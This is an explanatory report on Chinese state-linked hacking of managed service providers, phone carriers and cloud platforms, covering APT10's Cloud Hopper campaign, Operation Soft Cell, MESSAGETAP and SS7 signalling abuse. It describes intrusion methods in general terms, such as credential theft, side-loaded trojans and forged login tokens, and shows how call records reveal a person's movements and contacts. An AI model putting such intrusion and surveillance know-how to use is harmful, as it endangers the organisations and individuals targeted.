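# Chinese state hacking campaigns against telecom carriers, cloud platforms and managed service providers

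## How access to a provider becomes access to its customers

Since about 2012, hackers working for the Chinese state have often reached their targets through the companies that serve them. They break into a phone carrier, an outsourced IT firm or a cloud platform, then read, copy or alter its customers' data. A downstream customer is an organisation that has given a provider access to its systems, which an intruder can then reach through the provider. Even good defences may not help the customer, because the intruder uses a connection the customer approved.

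Much of this activity is espionage. Some of it is prepositioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to disrupt it later, for instance in a war. Outsiders cannot always tell the two apart. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) points out that a foothold gained for spying can later be used for an attack.

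### What providers see and control

A managed service provider (MSP) runs other companies' computers and networks for them. This usually requires a trusted network connection and privileged access, such as administrator rights, to the customer's machines, according to five countries' cybersecurity agencies in *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2022). The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) gives examples such as backing up a client's data, monitoring its systems, and managing its routers, switches and firewalls. Under the British definition, an MSP must provide continuing management through a connection to the client, which excludes a firm that installs a system and then leaves, or one that sells software and occasionally patches it. British law does not yet regulate the security of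 this work. A bill that would do so was still in Parliament on 24 November 2026, when the House of Commons considered amendments from the Lords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

A carrier runs a phone or internet backbone network, and an internet service provider (ISP) is a carrier that sells internet access. Large backbone routers move traffic across the carrier's network and to other carriers. Provider edge routers connect that network to its customers, and customer edge routers sit at the customer's end of the line. Carriers also hold call detail records and lawful intercept systems, which interest spies more than most traffic does. A call detail record is the log entry for a call or message, showing who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower. A lawful intercept system is equipment that a carrier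 must keep to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage or finished software such as email over the internet. Many customers share the same service, each in a separate area called a tenant. A cloud identity service controls who can log in. It checks a user's password and any second proof of identity, then issues a login token, a small piece of data that the email or file service accepts instead of checking again. The identity service signs each token with a secret signing key, and other services accept the token as genuine because of that signature. An AI host, a company that runs the computers on which AI models train or serve users, may also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

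All these companies have too many machines to configure one at a time, so their engineers use management systems, also called the control plane, to configure many devices or customer networks at once. This software has to hold working credentials for everything it manages. Some firms also buy privileged access management (PAM) products, which store administrator credentials and give them to staff as needed. These products are meant to make theft harder, but they also gather the credentials in one place.

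### A stolen account at an invented provider

A hypothetical MSP has 200 clients, including a law firm, a hospital and an aircraft parts maker. One technician has an account with administrator rights at all 200, because faults can occur at any hour and whoever is on shift must be able to fix them.

An attacker enters the MSP's network through its remote-access gateway, which, like a router or firewall, is an edge device that sits between a network and the internet. The attacker uses a zero-day, a software flaw exploited before the maker has a fix. An older, unpatched flaw would also have worked, and a phishing email might have. Once inside, the attacker copies the technician's password and the token from a login that is still active.

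On a Tuesday evening, the thief signs in as the technician. The connection appears to come from a home router in the technician's city. That router belongs to a relay network, a set of hijacked or rented devices through which attackers route traffic to hide its origin. The U.S. Department of Defense describes one such network that Chinese state-sponsored hackers built from 200,000 infected devices around the world, including home-office routers. From the MSP's management system, the thief opens a session on a file server at the parts maker. The parts maker's firewall allows the session because it comes from the MSP's address over the link that the two companies set up when they signed the contract. The thief lists the folders, packs the engineering drawings into an archive and sends it to the MSP along the nightly backup's route, and from there to the internet.

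The thief has installed nothing on the server, so an antivirus program has no malicious file to find. This technique is called living off the land: the intruder uses tools already present on a system instead of malware, so that the activity looks ordinary. The parts maker's log shows the right account, the expected address and a tool that the MSP uses every week, while the MSP's own log shows a technician at work. To notice anything, someone would have to compare both logs with the list of repair jobs and ask why the technician opened a server on which no client had reported a fault, and nobody will do that by hand for 200 clients.

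Hackers who breach a provider may care about only three or four of its customers. The others might lose nothing and never learn that the hackers could have entered their systems too.

How far the damage spreads depends on decisions the MSP and its clients made before the intrusion. The NCSC and its partners recommend separate administrator credentials for each client, so that one stolen password opens only one network. They also warn that customers can forget to disable an MSP's accounts when a contract ends, which means an intruder may reach former clients too. Because intrusions can go undetected for months, the agencies advise keeping the most important logs for at least six months. A client that keeps them for only thirty days may discover an intrusion but be unable to determine what was stolen.

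Real cases follow the same pattern, though not all of them have been traced to China. In May 2024 hackers got into the payroll system of Britain's Ministry of Defence through a managed service provider (MSP), putting the personal data of around 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans at risk. The UK government cites the case as a reason to regulate MSPs but does not say who was responsible.

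### Administrator rights, traffic in transit and the power to vouch for identity

The technician's account gave the thief administrator rights, the broadest kind of access a provider can lose. An administrator can read files, change settings, switch off logging and create accounts that will still work after the technician's password changes. But the intruder has to act on the customer's own machines, which leaves traces. Even if these look ordinary, a customer that keeps good logs can search for them.

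An intruder on a carrier's router can copy a customer's traffic without touching the customer's computers, so the customer's logs hold no record of it. Agencies of 13 countries describe the method in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory led by the US National Security Agency. The intruders turn on traffic mirroring, a standard diagnostic function that copies what passes through a router to another port. They also set up tunnels, which wrap traffic inside other traffic, to redirect data or carry it out of the network. Encryption hides the content of much of what they collect, but it does not hide that two parties were in contact, or when, and that can be enough for an intelligence service. The agencies conclude that data stolen from carriers, hotels and transport companies can let Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications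 and movements around the world.

An intruder on that path, called an adversary-in-the-middle, may be able to change traffic as well as read it. For example, when a computer requests a software update, the intruder can try to send back a malicious file. The NSA and its partners also found intruders crossing from one network into the next through carriers' private links to one another and to their customers.

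Anyone who holds a provider's signing key can vouch for the identity of its users. They do not need to steal a password, because a token forged with the key indicates that the user has already passed the login checks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, wrote in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that someone with a valid key can grant themselves access to any information or system within that key's domain. The size of that domain depends on how the provider has divided its service. In the 2023 intrusion, the key combined with a second flaw could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's business email service, anywhere in the world.

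One kind of access often leads to another. Administrator rights on a router let hackers see the traffic that crosses it, which may include other administrators' logins. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, records that Salt Typhoon cracked weakly protected passwords from routers' configuration files. The group also changed devices' login settings to weaken the checks and send information to its own machines.

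### How the groups got their names

Security companies each have their own system for naming the groups they track. Microsoft uses weather terms. "Typhoon" marks a group that it traces to China, and the word before it identifies the group. "Storm" with a four-digit number is a temporary label for activity whose origin or identity Microsoft has not yet established with high confidence. Microsoft now lists Storm-0558, which used the signing key described above, as Antique Typhoon, but most writing about the case keeps the older name. CrowdStrike gives Chinese state groups names ending in PANDA, and its *Naming Names* describes OPERATOR PANDA as a group that targets telecommunications. Other names start with APT, for "advanced persistent threat", or with UNC, which Google's Mandiant unit uses for activity it has not yet categorised.

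Two names for one group seldom cover exactly the same activity, because each company sees only the networks it watches and classifies what it finds by its own rules. The NSA and its partners caution that the industry's names may not correspond one to one with what they track, and MITRE links Salt Typhoon only with "activities resembling" other firms' groups. Microsoft lists FamousSparrow as another name for Salt Typhoon, while the agencies omit it and include RedMike and UNC5807, which Microsoft does not list. CrowdStrike's WICKED PANDA appears in Microsoft's list beside two different Typhoon groups. The two companies have begun to reconcile their lists, and CrowdStrike reports that they have matched more than 80 groups.

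The aliases below come from Microsoft's list, with the agencies' two additions for Salt Typhoon.

| Usual name | Microsoft's current name | Other names | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT10 | Purple Typhoon | STONE PANDA, MenuPass, Red Apollo | Break-ins at MSPs |
| APT41 | Brass Typhoon | BARIUM, WICKED PANDA | Spying on phone carriers, among much else |
| GALLIUM | Granite Typhoon | PHANTOM PANDA | Spying on phone carriers |
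| LIMINAL PANDA | Pepper Typhoon | CL-STA-0969 | Spying on phone carriers |
| Volt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon | VANGUARD PANDA, BRONZE SILHOUETTE | Prepositioning in critical infrastructure |
| Storm-0558 | Antique Typhoon | none listed | Forged logins to Microsoft's cloud email |
| Salt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon | OPERATOR PANDA, GhostEmperor, FamousSparrow, RedMike, UNC5807 | Break-ins at carriers |
| Silk Typhoon | Silk Typhoon | HAFNIUM, MURKY PANDA | Theft of access from IT service providers |
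| LuoYu, Evasive Panda, Blackwood, PlushDaemon (four separate groups) | none listed | none listed | Tampering with software updates in transit |

### Who directs them, and how sure the attribution is

Two Chinese institutions come up repeatedly. The Ministry of State Security handles counterintelligence and non-military foreign intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) calls it the country's premier spy agency. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military. Its Cyberspace Force has reported directly to the top military command since a reorganisation in April 2024.

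Private contractors do much of the hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* describes charges unsealed in March 2025 over one of them, i-Soon. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. According to the indictment, the company did some jobs on order and in other cases hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards, so "state-sponsored" hacking can include break-ins that no agency requested.

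Public attribution rests on four kinds of document, which carry different weight. An indictment names people and specific acts, but it remains an allegation until a court tests it, which will not happen while the defendants are out of reach. All ten defendants in the i-Soon case were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Sanctions also name people and companies, and a government can impose them without a trial. Joint advisories give network defenders extensive technical detail but usually contain much less about how the agencies know who was responsible. The 2025 advisory on carriers links the intrusions to three Chinese companies that serve PLA and Ministry of State Security units, but does not give the evidence for this. Company reports often include more of their technical evidence, but the firms that publish them sell protection against the groups they describe.

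Together, these make a strong case that the main campaigns come from China. Competing companies and many governments have reached that conclusion, though the governments share intelligence and so did not all reach it independently. It is much harder to identify the ministry, unit or contractor responsible. For Salt Typhoon, the U.S. Department of Defense holds one Chinese cybersecurity firm responsible for the 2024 intrusions at American carriers, while the advisory names three companies "at least" for a wider set of operations.

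China denies involvement. Its officials have usually blamed criminals for Volt Typhoon's intrusions or turned the accusation back on the United States. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of a partial exception. At a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to US support for Taiwan. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the newspaper's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission, but the account comes from anonymous sources.

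## The Cloud Hopper compromise of managed service providers, 2014 to 2018

Cloud Hopper was a spying campaign in which the Chinese group APT10 broke into large managed service providers and used that access to enter their clients' networks. The name comes from *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), a report by the accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems, both of which had been helping victims deal with the intrusions since late 2016. Kris McConkey, a PwC investigator in London, had seen the first signs in early 2016 during a routine security audit at a consulting firm. The intruders had come in through the firm's cloud provider. McConkey's team at first thought this was unusual, but then found the same pattern at other clients, according to *Ghosts in the Clouds*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Barry and Volz, 2019).

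Before Cloud Hopper, many companies had assumed that their data was safe with a large IT firm, and the providers had advertised their security. Outsourcing also cost less than running systems in-house. But each managed service provider adds privileged accounts to its customer's network, which gives an attacker more accounts to steal, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Exploiting Managed Service Providers* (2018).

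The campaign's starting date is uncertain. PwC and BAE Systems were almost sure that APT10 was targeting several MSPs from 2016 and thought it had probably begun by 2014, the year US prosecutors also give. Barry and Volz trace one break-in, at the mining company Rio Tinto, to 2013.

### From a phishing email to a client's files

APT10 usually started with an email. The hackers researched the recipient and attached a document on a subject that person would care about. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), the indictment of two alleged members of the group, describes an earlier campaign in which employees of a helicopter manufacturer received a message headed "C17 Antenna problems", apparently from a communications company. Opening the attached Word file installed malware. At the MSPs, the hackers sometimes emailed administrators with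 high-level access and sometimes got in through a contractor's systems.

The hackers used remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer. One of these, PlugX, could record keystrokes, take screenshots and download files. CISA's *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors* (2017) explains how it got past antivirus software. The hackers placed three files together: a harmless program, a malicious library with the same name as one the program normally loads, and the trojan itself in encoded form. When the program started, it loaded the false library, which decoded the trojan directly into memory, so the disk never held a readable copy. The trojan then contacted a domain name under the hackers' control. They could move to a new server by changing the address behind that name, without touching the infected machine. Prosecutors count about 1,300 such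 domains in the MSP campaign.

The hackers then used tools such as Mimikatz to steal login details from domain controllers, the servers that check logins across a Windows network. Most of the MSP credentials they obtained carried administrator rights. From then on they relied much less on malware. CISA found that they mainly impersonated users, keeping trojans on a few key machines as a second way in. They also infected unimportant computers that administrators were unlikely to examine.

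With an administrator's password, the hackers could use Remote Desktop, a standard Windows feature for controlling another computer, to move from the MSP to a client. They looked for jump servers, the machines through which an MSP's staff reach client systems, and for computers on both networks that accepted the same credentials. This let them into client machines where they had never installed anything. They could also move from a client back into the MSP.

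The hackers packed stolen data into compressed archives, often in the Recycle Bin. They used ordinary tools such as Microsoft's Robocopy to copy the archives to the MSP or to another victim's network, and collected them from there. One firm discovered that the hackers had been using its network to store data from at least five companies. The group usually deleted the archives afterwards, which made it hard for victims to tell which files they had lost.

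Several teams seem to have shared the work. McConkey named one the "Tuesday team" because it came in to check that the stolen passwords still worked, and another group often arrived a few days later to take the data. Their skill varied. PwC and BAE Systems watched one intruder spend more than an hour trying to connect PlugX to the internet from a computer with no internet access.

ITPro's *NCSC accuses China of targeting global MSPs in malicious cyber campaign* quotes a British alert from December 2018 that describes the targeting methods as "not highly sophisticated" and adds that basic security measures could often limit the damage. Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the US National Security Agency, considered the campaign hard to defend against. Both judgements are reasonable because most of the tools were ordinary but arrived over a connection the client trusted.

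### The indictment of Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong

In December 2018 US prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft. Both men worked for Huaying Haitai, a technology company in Tianjin. Prosecutors allege that both registered domains, and that Zhu also took part in the hacking and recruited others, while Zhang developed malware.

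The indictment covers two campaigns. In the MSP campaign, which began in 2014, APT10 allegedly broke into a provider with offices in New York and compromised its data and that of clients in at least 12 countries. Prosecutors list 14 unnamed victim companies, including a global bank, a mining company and a biotechnology firm. In the other campaign, which began in 2006, the group allegedly broke directly into the computers of more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies in at least 12 American states and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Some news coverage has merged the two campaigns' figures. NewsinEnglish.no, for example, wrote that Cloud Hopper may have hit as many as 45 companies in 12 countries.

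Prosecutors also allege that APT10 compromised more than 40 computers to steal US Navy data, including the names, Social Security numbers and salary details of more than 100,000 personnel. The indictment does not link this theft to an MSP.

According to the indictment, the two men "acted in association with" the Tianjin State Security Bureau, a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors do not set out their evidence for that link. PwC and BAE Systems published evidence for a weaker conclusion, that the group is based in China. They found that its members registered domains and built most of their malware during Chinese office hours, with a two-hour break at midday. Other countries share that time zone, and one family of malware did not fit the pattern, but the choice of targets and the overlap with servers from older APT10 operations also pointed to China.

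In the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the NCSC assesses that APT10 was almost certainly responsible for the campaign and "highly likely" to have a lasting relationship with the ministry. British ministers then judged the ministry responsible. Britain had never before publicly blamed part of the Chinese government for a hacking campaign. Australia, Canada, Germany and New Zealand were among the countries that backed the American accusation. China's foreign ministry called the charges "warrantless accusations".

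### The providers and clients behind the indictment

Prosecutors named no victims, but journalists identified many. The Reuters investigation *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) listed eight providers: Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Computer Sciences Corporation, DXC Technology, IBM, Dimension Data, Fujitsu, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services. HPE merged its services business with Computer Sciences Corporation in 2017 to create DXC, so the list partly overlaps. Barry and Volz later put the total at a dozen or more, including Canada's CGI and Finland's Tieto. IBM said it had no evidence that hackers had compromised sensitive corporate data.

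Both investigations relied on internal documents as well as interviews, and several clients disputed or played down the findings.

| Client | Provider | What the journalists reported | What the client said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, telecoms equipment | HPE | Five hacks from 2014 to 2017; intruders searched internal systems and altered logs | No evidence of its infrastructure serving in a successful attack on a customer |
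| Sabre, travel bookings | HP, later HPE | At least four machines sending large amounts of data to an outside server in 2015 | No loss of traveller data; no comment on other data |
| Huntington Ingalls, US Navy shipbuilder | HPE | A subsidiary's computers connecting to an APT10 server in early 2017 | Confident that no breach of its data occurred through HPE or DXC |
| SKF, manufacturing | HPE | A breach that HPE investigated under a codename | No sign of access to commercially sensitive information |
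| Rio Tinto, mining | CGI | A breach as far back as 2013 | No comment |
| Philips, electronics and health care | HPE | Access to systems holding medical research | Intrusion attempts "addressed" to date |

These denials are hard to test. The hackers deleted files and changed logs, so a company that finds no evidence of theft may still have lost data. However, access to a network does not prove theft. Barry and Volz identified hundreds of companies that used the breached providers, including Deutsche Bank and Allianz, but this shows only that those companies were exposed. Allianz said it had found no trace of APT10.

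### Why the hackers kept coming back

HPE's predecessor, Hewlett Packard, first found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012. Outside experts dated the infections to January 2010 or earlier. The earliest intruders may not have been APT10, because Western officials told Reuters that several Chinese groups took part in the attacks. The company mapped the hackers' footholds and tried to remove them all at once, but the hackers returned, and the cycle went on for at least five years.

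The hackers repeatedly copied whole directories of credentials, which let them impersonate hundreds of employees. They also took large amounts of data shortly before defenders planned to evict them. Barry and Volz attribute this timing to the hackers' access to HPE's own incident response team, which let them watch the team clean a system and then go back in. HPE told some clients that their networks were clear without noticing that the hackers had re-entered them.

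The number of compromised systems made the hackers harder to remove. A presentation to HPE executives in late 2016 listed up to 122 compromised systems under HPE's management and another 102 due to move to DXC. Many of these machines served more than one client. Because the hackers could move between the provider's network and its clients' networks in either direction, clearing the provider's network would not have kept them out if they still had access to a client's.

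Ericsson, a client of HPE, repelled a wave of attacks in 2015. In September 2016, at the start of a response named "Pinot Noir", its security staff found the hackers inside again and traced the entry point to the connection with HPE.

In early 2017 security firms, providers and dozens of victims worked together to try to evict APT10 from the compromised networks. They added fake weekend trips to IT executives' calendars so that the hackers would think nobody suspected them. Then, outside the hackers' usual working hours, they shut down the stolen accounts and isolated the infected servers. The operation disrupted APT10 where it already had access, but the group soon reappeared at new targets, including IBM, and now hid its traffic behind several layers of anonymous servers.

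### What the providers told their clients

Many clients learned of the breaches late or were told very little about them. Stubbs and colleagues found that providers withheld information because they feared legal liability and bad publicity. In the Sabre case, two former HPE employees said that managers grudgingly let the company's security staff investigate and warned them not to tell the client everything. "Limiting knowledge to the customer was key," one said. In a 2016 memo, HPE's lawyers told staff on another investigation, White Wolf, not to share anything about it with anyone outside the project.

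Governments had little power to change this. Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said her department had asked providers to warn their customers but could not force them to. Investigators told Barry and Volz that many large providers had stonewalled clients, and that the department was working on new federal contract terms that would require providers to cooperate with future investigations.

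HPE said it had worked diligently to protect its customers and strongly disputed any suggestion that it had not cooperated fully with the authorities. That denial does not address what HPE told its clients, though it did notify at least one, American Airlines, in 2015. Sabre disclosed an incident the same year involving servers that a third party managed, but did not name HP.

A provider can have a good reason to stay silent during an investigation. If hackers are reading its email, a warning to hundreds of clients will probably reach them too, and the 2017 eviction depended on surprise. This justifies a delay of weeks or months, but it does not explain why a provider would withhold details after an eviction. A client that hears nothing does not know to change its passwords or to search its logs while it still has them. Reuters concluded in 2019 that many victims might still not know they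 had been hacked.

In the British NCSC's *Advice on managing enterprise security published after major cyber campaign detected* (2017), chief executive Ciaran Martin told organisations that "they cannot outsource their risk". The agency recommended independent audits of MSPs and advised customers to treat any provider that would not share information with extreme caution.

A customer's security now depended on its provider's defences and on whether the provider would admit that they had failed. The campaign does not show, however, that companies would have been safer running their own systems. APT10 had broken into dozens of companies and agencies directly since 2006, and a small firm may well have weaker defences than its provider.

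### Visma publishes its own breach

Visma, a Norwegian provider of business software and IT services with at least 850,000 customers, was much more open about its breach. According to CRN's *The Wipro Breach*, hackers first entered its network on 17 August 2018 with remote-access credentials stolen from an employee, and returned repeatedly over the next two weeks. Visma discovered and stopped the attack in September. It then worked with the security companies Rapid7 and Recorded Future, Norway's cyber response centre and the police security service.

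In February 2019 Visma, a Norwegian managed service provider, let Recorded Future name it as a victim in *APT10 Targeted Norwegian MSP and US Companies in Sustained Campaign*. The report gave other companies technical details to search for. The two other victims, a law firm and a clothing company, stayed anonymous. Visma's chief security officer argued that keeping such incidents secret leaves the public unable to defend itself.

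Visma's breach was easier to disclose than HPE's because the company caught the intruders within weeks and could report that they had compromised no client data, although an executive called the attack potentially catastrophic. Visma waited about five months to go public. CyberScoop's *Hack of billion-dollar Norwegian firm is tied to Chinese espionage group APT10* reports that Visma held back a general alert until it had what it considered conclusive evidence of who was responsible.

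The identity of the hackers is less certain than the account of the break-in at Visma. Recorded Future named APT10 with high confidence but based this partly on the US Justice Department's recent disclosures, so its finding does not independently confirm the American case. Visma was also a client and supplier of Recorded Future.

### China's promises and the Western response

In 2015 China agreed with the United States, and separately with Britain, not to conduct or support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. It made similar commitments in the G20 and, in November 2016, in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). These commitments did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

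The American and British agreements did not stop APT10. PwC and BAE Systems saw the group's resources and activity increase sharply in 2016, within months of the deals. Whether China broke the agreements depends on why the hackers took the data. Stealing the Navy personnel records would count as ordinary espionage, and stealing Sabre's travel bookings might too. Mining and car-parts companies look more like commercial targets, and the British government judged it highly likely that the hackers had used their access for commercial espionage.

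There is little public evidence of who benefited. PwC and BAE Systems noted that the targets matched industries in China's economic plans, but those plans cover so much of manufacturing and technology that many large companies would match. At the end of 2019, Barry and Volz reported that much remained unknown about how China meant to use the data. One campaign is also not enough to show whether the agreements reduced commercial hacking by other Chinese groups.

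American officials originally planned to impose sanctions on Chinese organisations and name about six people, some with direct ties to Chinese intelligence, former officials told Barry and Volz. The administration spent months debating what to disclose and how a case might disrupt trade talks, and the indictment named only Zhu and Zhang. In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on two men, Zhang and Gao Qiang, and on Huaying Haitai. It froze any assets they held in the EU and barred the two men from entry.

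Exposure made some extra work for APT10, which changed its malware and domains after the 2017 report, as it had after earlier ones. A former US intelligence official said intercepted communications showed Chinese operators celebrating their new fame. By late 2019, US officials and security firms were seeing less of the group, but McConkey thought it had probably become harder to detect. Thousands of internet addresses were still contacting APT10's network between April and mid-November 2019, although an infected computer can keep doing that long after the hackers have stopped using it. Other Chinese hackers, including Silk Typhoon, later stole access from IT suppliers.

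## Spying on phone carriers for call records, 2012 to 2023

The Cloud Hopper hackers broke into IT providers to reach files on the computers of the providers' clients. Hackers who break into a phone carrier may not need to go any further, because the carrier holds the information they want. It keeps call detail records to bill customers and run its network. A record includes the two phone numbers, the time and the cell tower, and can also include the make and version of the phone.

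A government can use call records to learn whom a person talks to, which devices they use and where they travel, according to the security company Cybereason's report *Operation Soft Cell* (Levi, Dahan and Serper, 2019). Axios' *China-linked group hacked 10 international cellphone providers* (2019) adds that the records might reveal that a senior official is secretly working for another country, or let a government follow an activist's movements. Like China, the United States seeks access to calling records, Menn (2021) reported for Reuters.

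Cybereason's chief executive, Lior Div, said the people under surveillance might never find out, because the hackers do not target them directly (Satter, 2019, *A Real-Life Thriller*).

### A week of records for an invented official

Suppose that hackers copy one week of records for an official at a trade ministry. The carrier identifies its towers by number, but it also keeps a list of where they stand, and with that list the records look like this:

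| Time | Event | Other party | Length | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 07:25 | Text received | Number A | | Hill Street |
| Mon 10:40 | Call received | Number B | 4 min | Ministry Square |
| Mon 18:10 | Text sent | Number A | | Ministry Square |
| Tue 09:05 | Call made | Number C | 6 min | Ministry Square |
| Tue 22:40 | Call received | Number D | 14 min | Hill Street |
| Wed 19:30 | Call made | Number D | 1 min | Riverside |
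| Thu 06:15 | Call made | Number E | 1 min | Hill Street |
| Thu 07:40 | Text sent | Number A | | Airport |
| Thu 13:15 | Call made | Number B | 9 min | Foreign carrier, neighbouring capital |
| Fri 20:50 | Text sent | Number A | | Airport |
| Sun 21:30 | Call received | Number D | 22 min | Hill Street |

On four of the seven days, the phone's first or last record comes from the Hill Street tower, so the official probably lives near there. The calls during office hours on Monday and Tuesday show where the official works. The official texts A on leaving work, before a flight and after landing. If A's own records show that A's phone also uses the Hill Street tower every night, A is probably the official's partner. B calls only during working hours, so B is more likely a colleague.

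A phone directory lists C as a cancer clinic and E as a taxi firm. The call-record entries for the taxi, the airport and the foreign carrier together show the dates and destination of a trip abroad.

D is a journalist and never appears in the records during office hours. On Wednesday evening, the official called D for one minute from Riverside, a district where the official neither lives nor works. If D's phone was using the same tower at 19:30, the two probably met.

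Some of these guesses could be wrong. A city tower serves many streets, a phone leaves a call record only when someone uses it, and the journalist might be related to the official. Several months of records would settle most of these doubts without anyone listening to a call. At the Virus Bulletin 2019 conference, the Cybereason researcher Amit Serper said that such data gives "a complete picture of a person" and their whereabouts through the day (Infosecurity Magazine, 2019).

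### Operation Soft Cell

In 2018 Cybereason found hackers inside the network of a carrier that had recently installed its software. They had entered through a vulnerable web server and installed a web shell, a small script that runs commands sent over the internet. From there they stole login details and took full control of a domain controller. They then created their own administrator accounts so they could return without stealing passwords again.

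The hackers withdrew each time defenders stopped them, then returned later with modified tools. Cybereason helped the carrier through four more waves of attack in six months. According to Tom's Guide, the hackers once installed their own private network connection deep inside a victim's network because it was quicker than going through a chain of hijacked machines. To extract data from a network segment with no internet connection, they used a program that relays traffic between networks.

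The hackers tried to take the carrier's entire directory of usernames and passwords, but they sought only certain people's call records. Whittaker (2019) reported for TechCrunch that they targeted at least 20 individuals and took very large amounts of data about them. Axios describes the targets as dissidents, military officials, spies and law enforcement agents. Cybereason named neither the people nor the carriers. Levi and colleagues also warned that hackers with this much control could shut down a mobile network, although the operation they describe was spying.

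Cybereason found the other victims through a mistake by the hackers, who used a different hostname for each operation but ran several operations from the same server. The researchers searched for malware connected to that server and found files that pointed to other carriers. CERT-EU's *Global espionage campaign targeting the telecommunications sector* (2019) counts at least ten victims, in Africa, the Middle East and Europe. Globes' *Israeli co Cybereason reveals huge telecom hack* reports that twelve carriers were attacked and 25 were warned, including some that Cybereason only suspected had been hit. No American carrier appeared to be among the targets.

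It is also unclear whether the campaign lasted seven years, as headlines suggested. Levi and colleagues date it to "at least 2012" in one place and "at least 2017" in another. Tom's Guide reconciles the dates by explaining that the main activity began in 2017 and some traces went back to 2012.

Cybereason concluded with "a high level of certainty" that the hackers were affiliated with China and thought they were probably APT10, the group behind Cloud Hopper. The hackers used several tools that APT10 had used and, like APT10, hid stolen data in the Recycle Bin. The registration details of their servers and domains pointed to China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But other groups could obtain much of the same software, and Div told reporters that the culprit was either APT10 or someone who wanted Cybereason to name APT10, according to Security Boulevard (2019).

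By 2021 Cybereason no longer identified Soft Cell as APT10 and could not match it to any other group. Soft Cell had some links to APT41, but they were too weak to settle the question. Cybereason remained highly confident that the group worked in China's interest. Other researchers use Microsoft's name for the group, GALLIUM, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Middle Eastern telecommunications providers* (2023) lists GALLIUM as a Chinese state actor that was still attacking carriers that year.

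### MESSAGETAP, a filter for text messages

Unlike call records, ordinary text messages show what people said, and they pass through the carrier's servers in a form the carrier can read. In 2019, investigators at Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, found malware on one of these servers at an unnamed carrier. The server was a short message service centre, which forwards texts and stores them while the recipient's phone is off. FireEye named the malware MESSAGETAP.

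The program looked for two files that the hackers had placed on the server, as MITRE's *MESSAGETAP* (2020) explains. One listed phone numbers and IMSI numbers, which identify subscribers to the mobile network, and the other listed keywords. MESSAGETAP loaded both lists into memory and deleted the files, so an administrator who later searched the disk would not have learned whom the hackers were watching. It then read all the traffic passing through the server and extracted each text, along with the sender's and recipient's numbers. If a phone number, IMSI number or keyword matched, it saved the text to a file for the hackers to collect.

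The keywords were of geopolitical interest, according to The Next Web (2019). During the same intrusion, the hackers also searched the carrier's databases for call records of high-ranking foreigners, FireEye wrote in a passage quoted in *China-linked APT41 group targets telecommunications companies with new backdoor* (Paganini, 2019). Call records can show which of an official's contacts matter, and the hackers can then add those contacts' numbers to the list for MESSAGETAP.

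FireEye could not establish how the hackers got in. It found that they targeted at least four other carriers in 2019, all outside China, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Group Steals SMS Messages via Telco Networks*. They had evidently studied how text messaging works, because the key they used to scramble their target lists was the web address of a technical standard for it.

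FireEye attributed MESSAGETAP to APT41 and described the operation as Chinese espionage. MITRE still lists the malware under that group. APT41 also steals for profit, and Google Cloud, which now includes Mandiant, says some of this crime may be outside the state's control. The choice of victims makes spying much more likely here, because a foreign official's call history is of little use to criminals seeking money.

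### Roaming links and SS7

Carriers have to exchange information about their customers for phones to work abroad. When the official in the example lands in the neighbouring capital and turns on the phone, the local carrier asks the home carrier whether this is a genuine customer and tells it which switch is serving the phone. The home carrier records which switch it is and uses that to forward calls.

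These messages are called signalling, and for decades most of them have used a set of protocols known as SS7. Engineers designed SS7 around 1980, when a small number of phone companies, many of them state monopolies, ran the world's networks. The engineers assumed that anyone able to send a message was a legitimate phone company. SS7 therefore has no built-in way to verify that a request comes from the carrier it names, or that the carrier has a good reason to make it.

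Someone with access to the signalling network can exploit this without breaking into the target's carrier. They send a query like one from a roaming partner, and the reply may disclose which switch or cell is serving the phone. *Bad Connection* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traces two covert location-tracking campaigns that abused the links between carriers. Citizen Lab suspects that commercial surveillance companies ran them, so a suspicious query is not in itself a sign of Chinese hacking.

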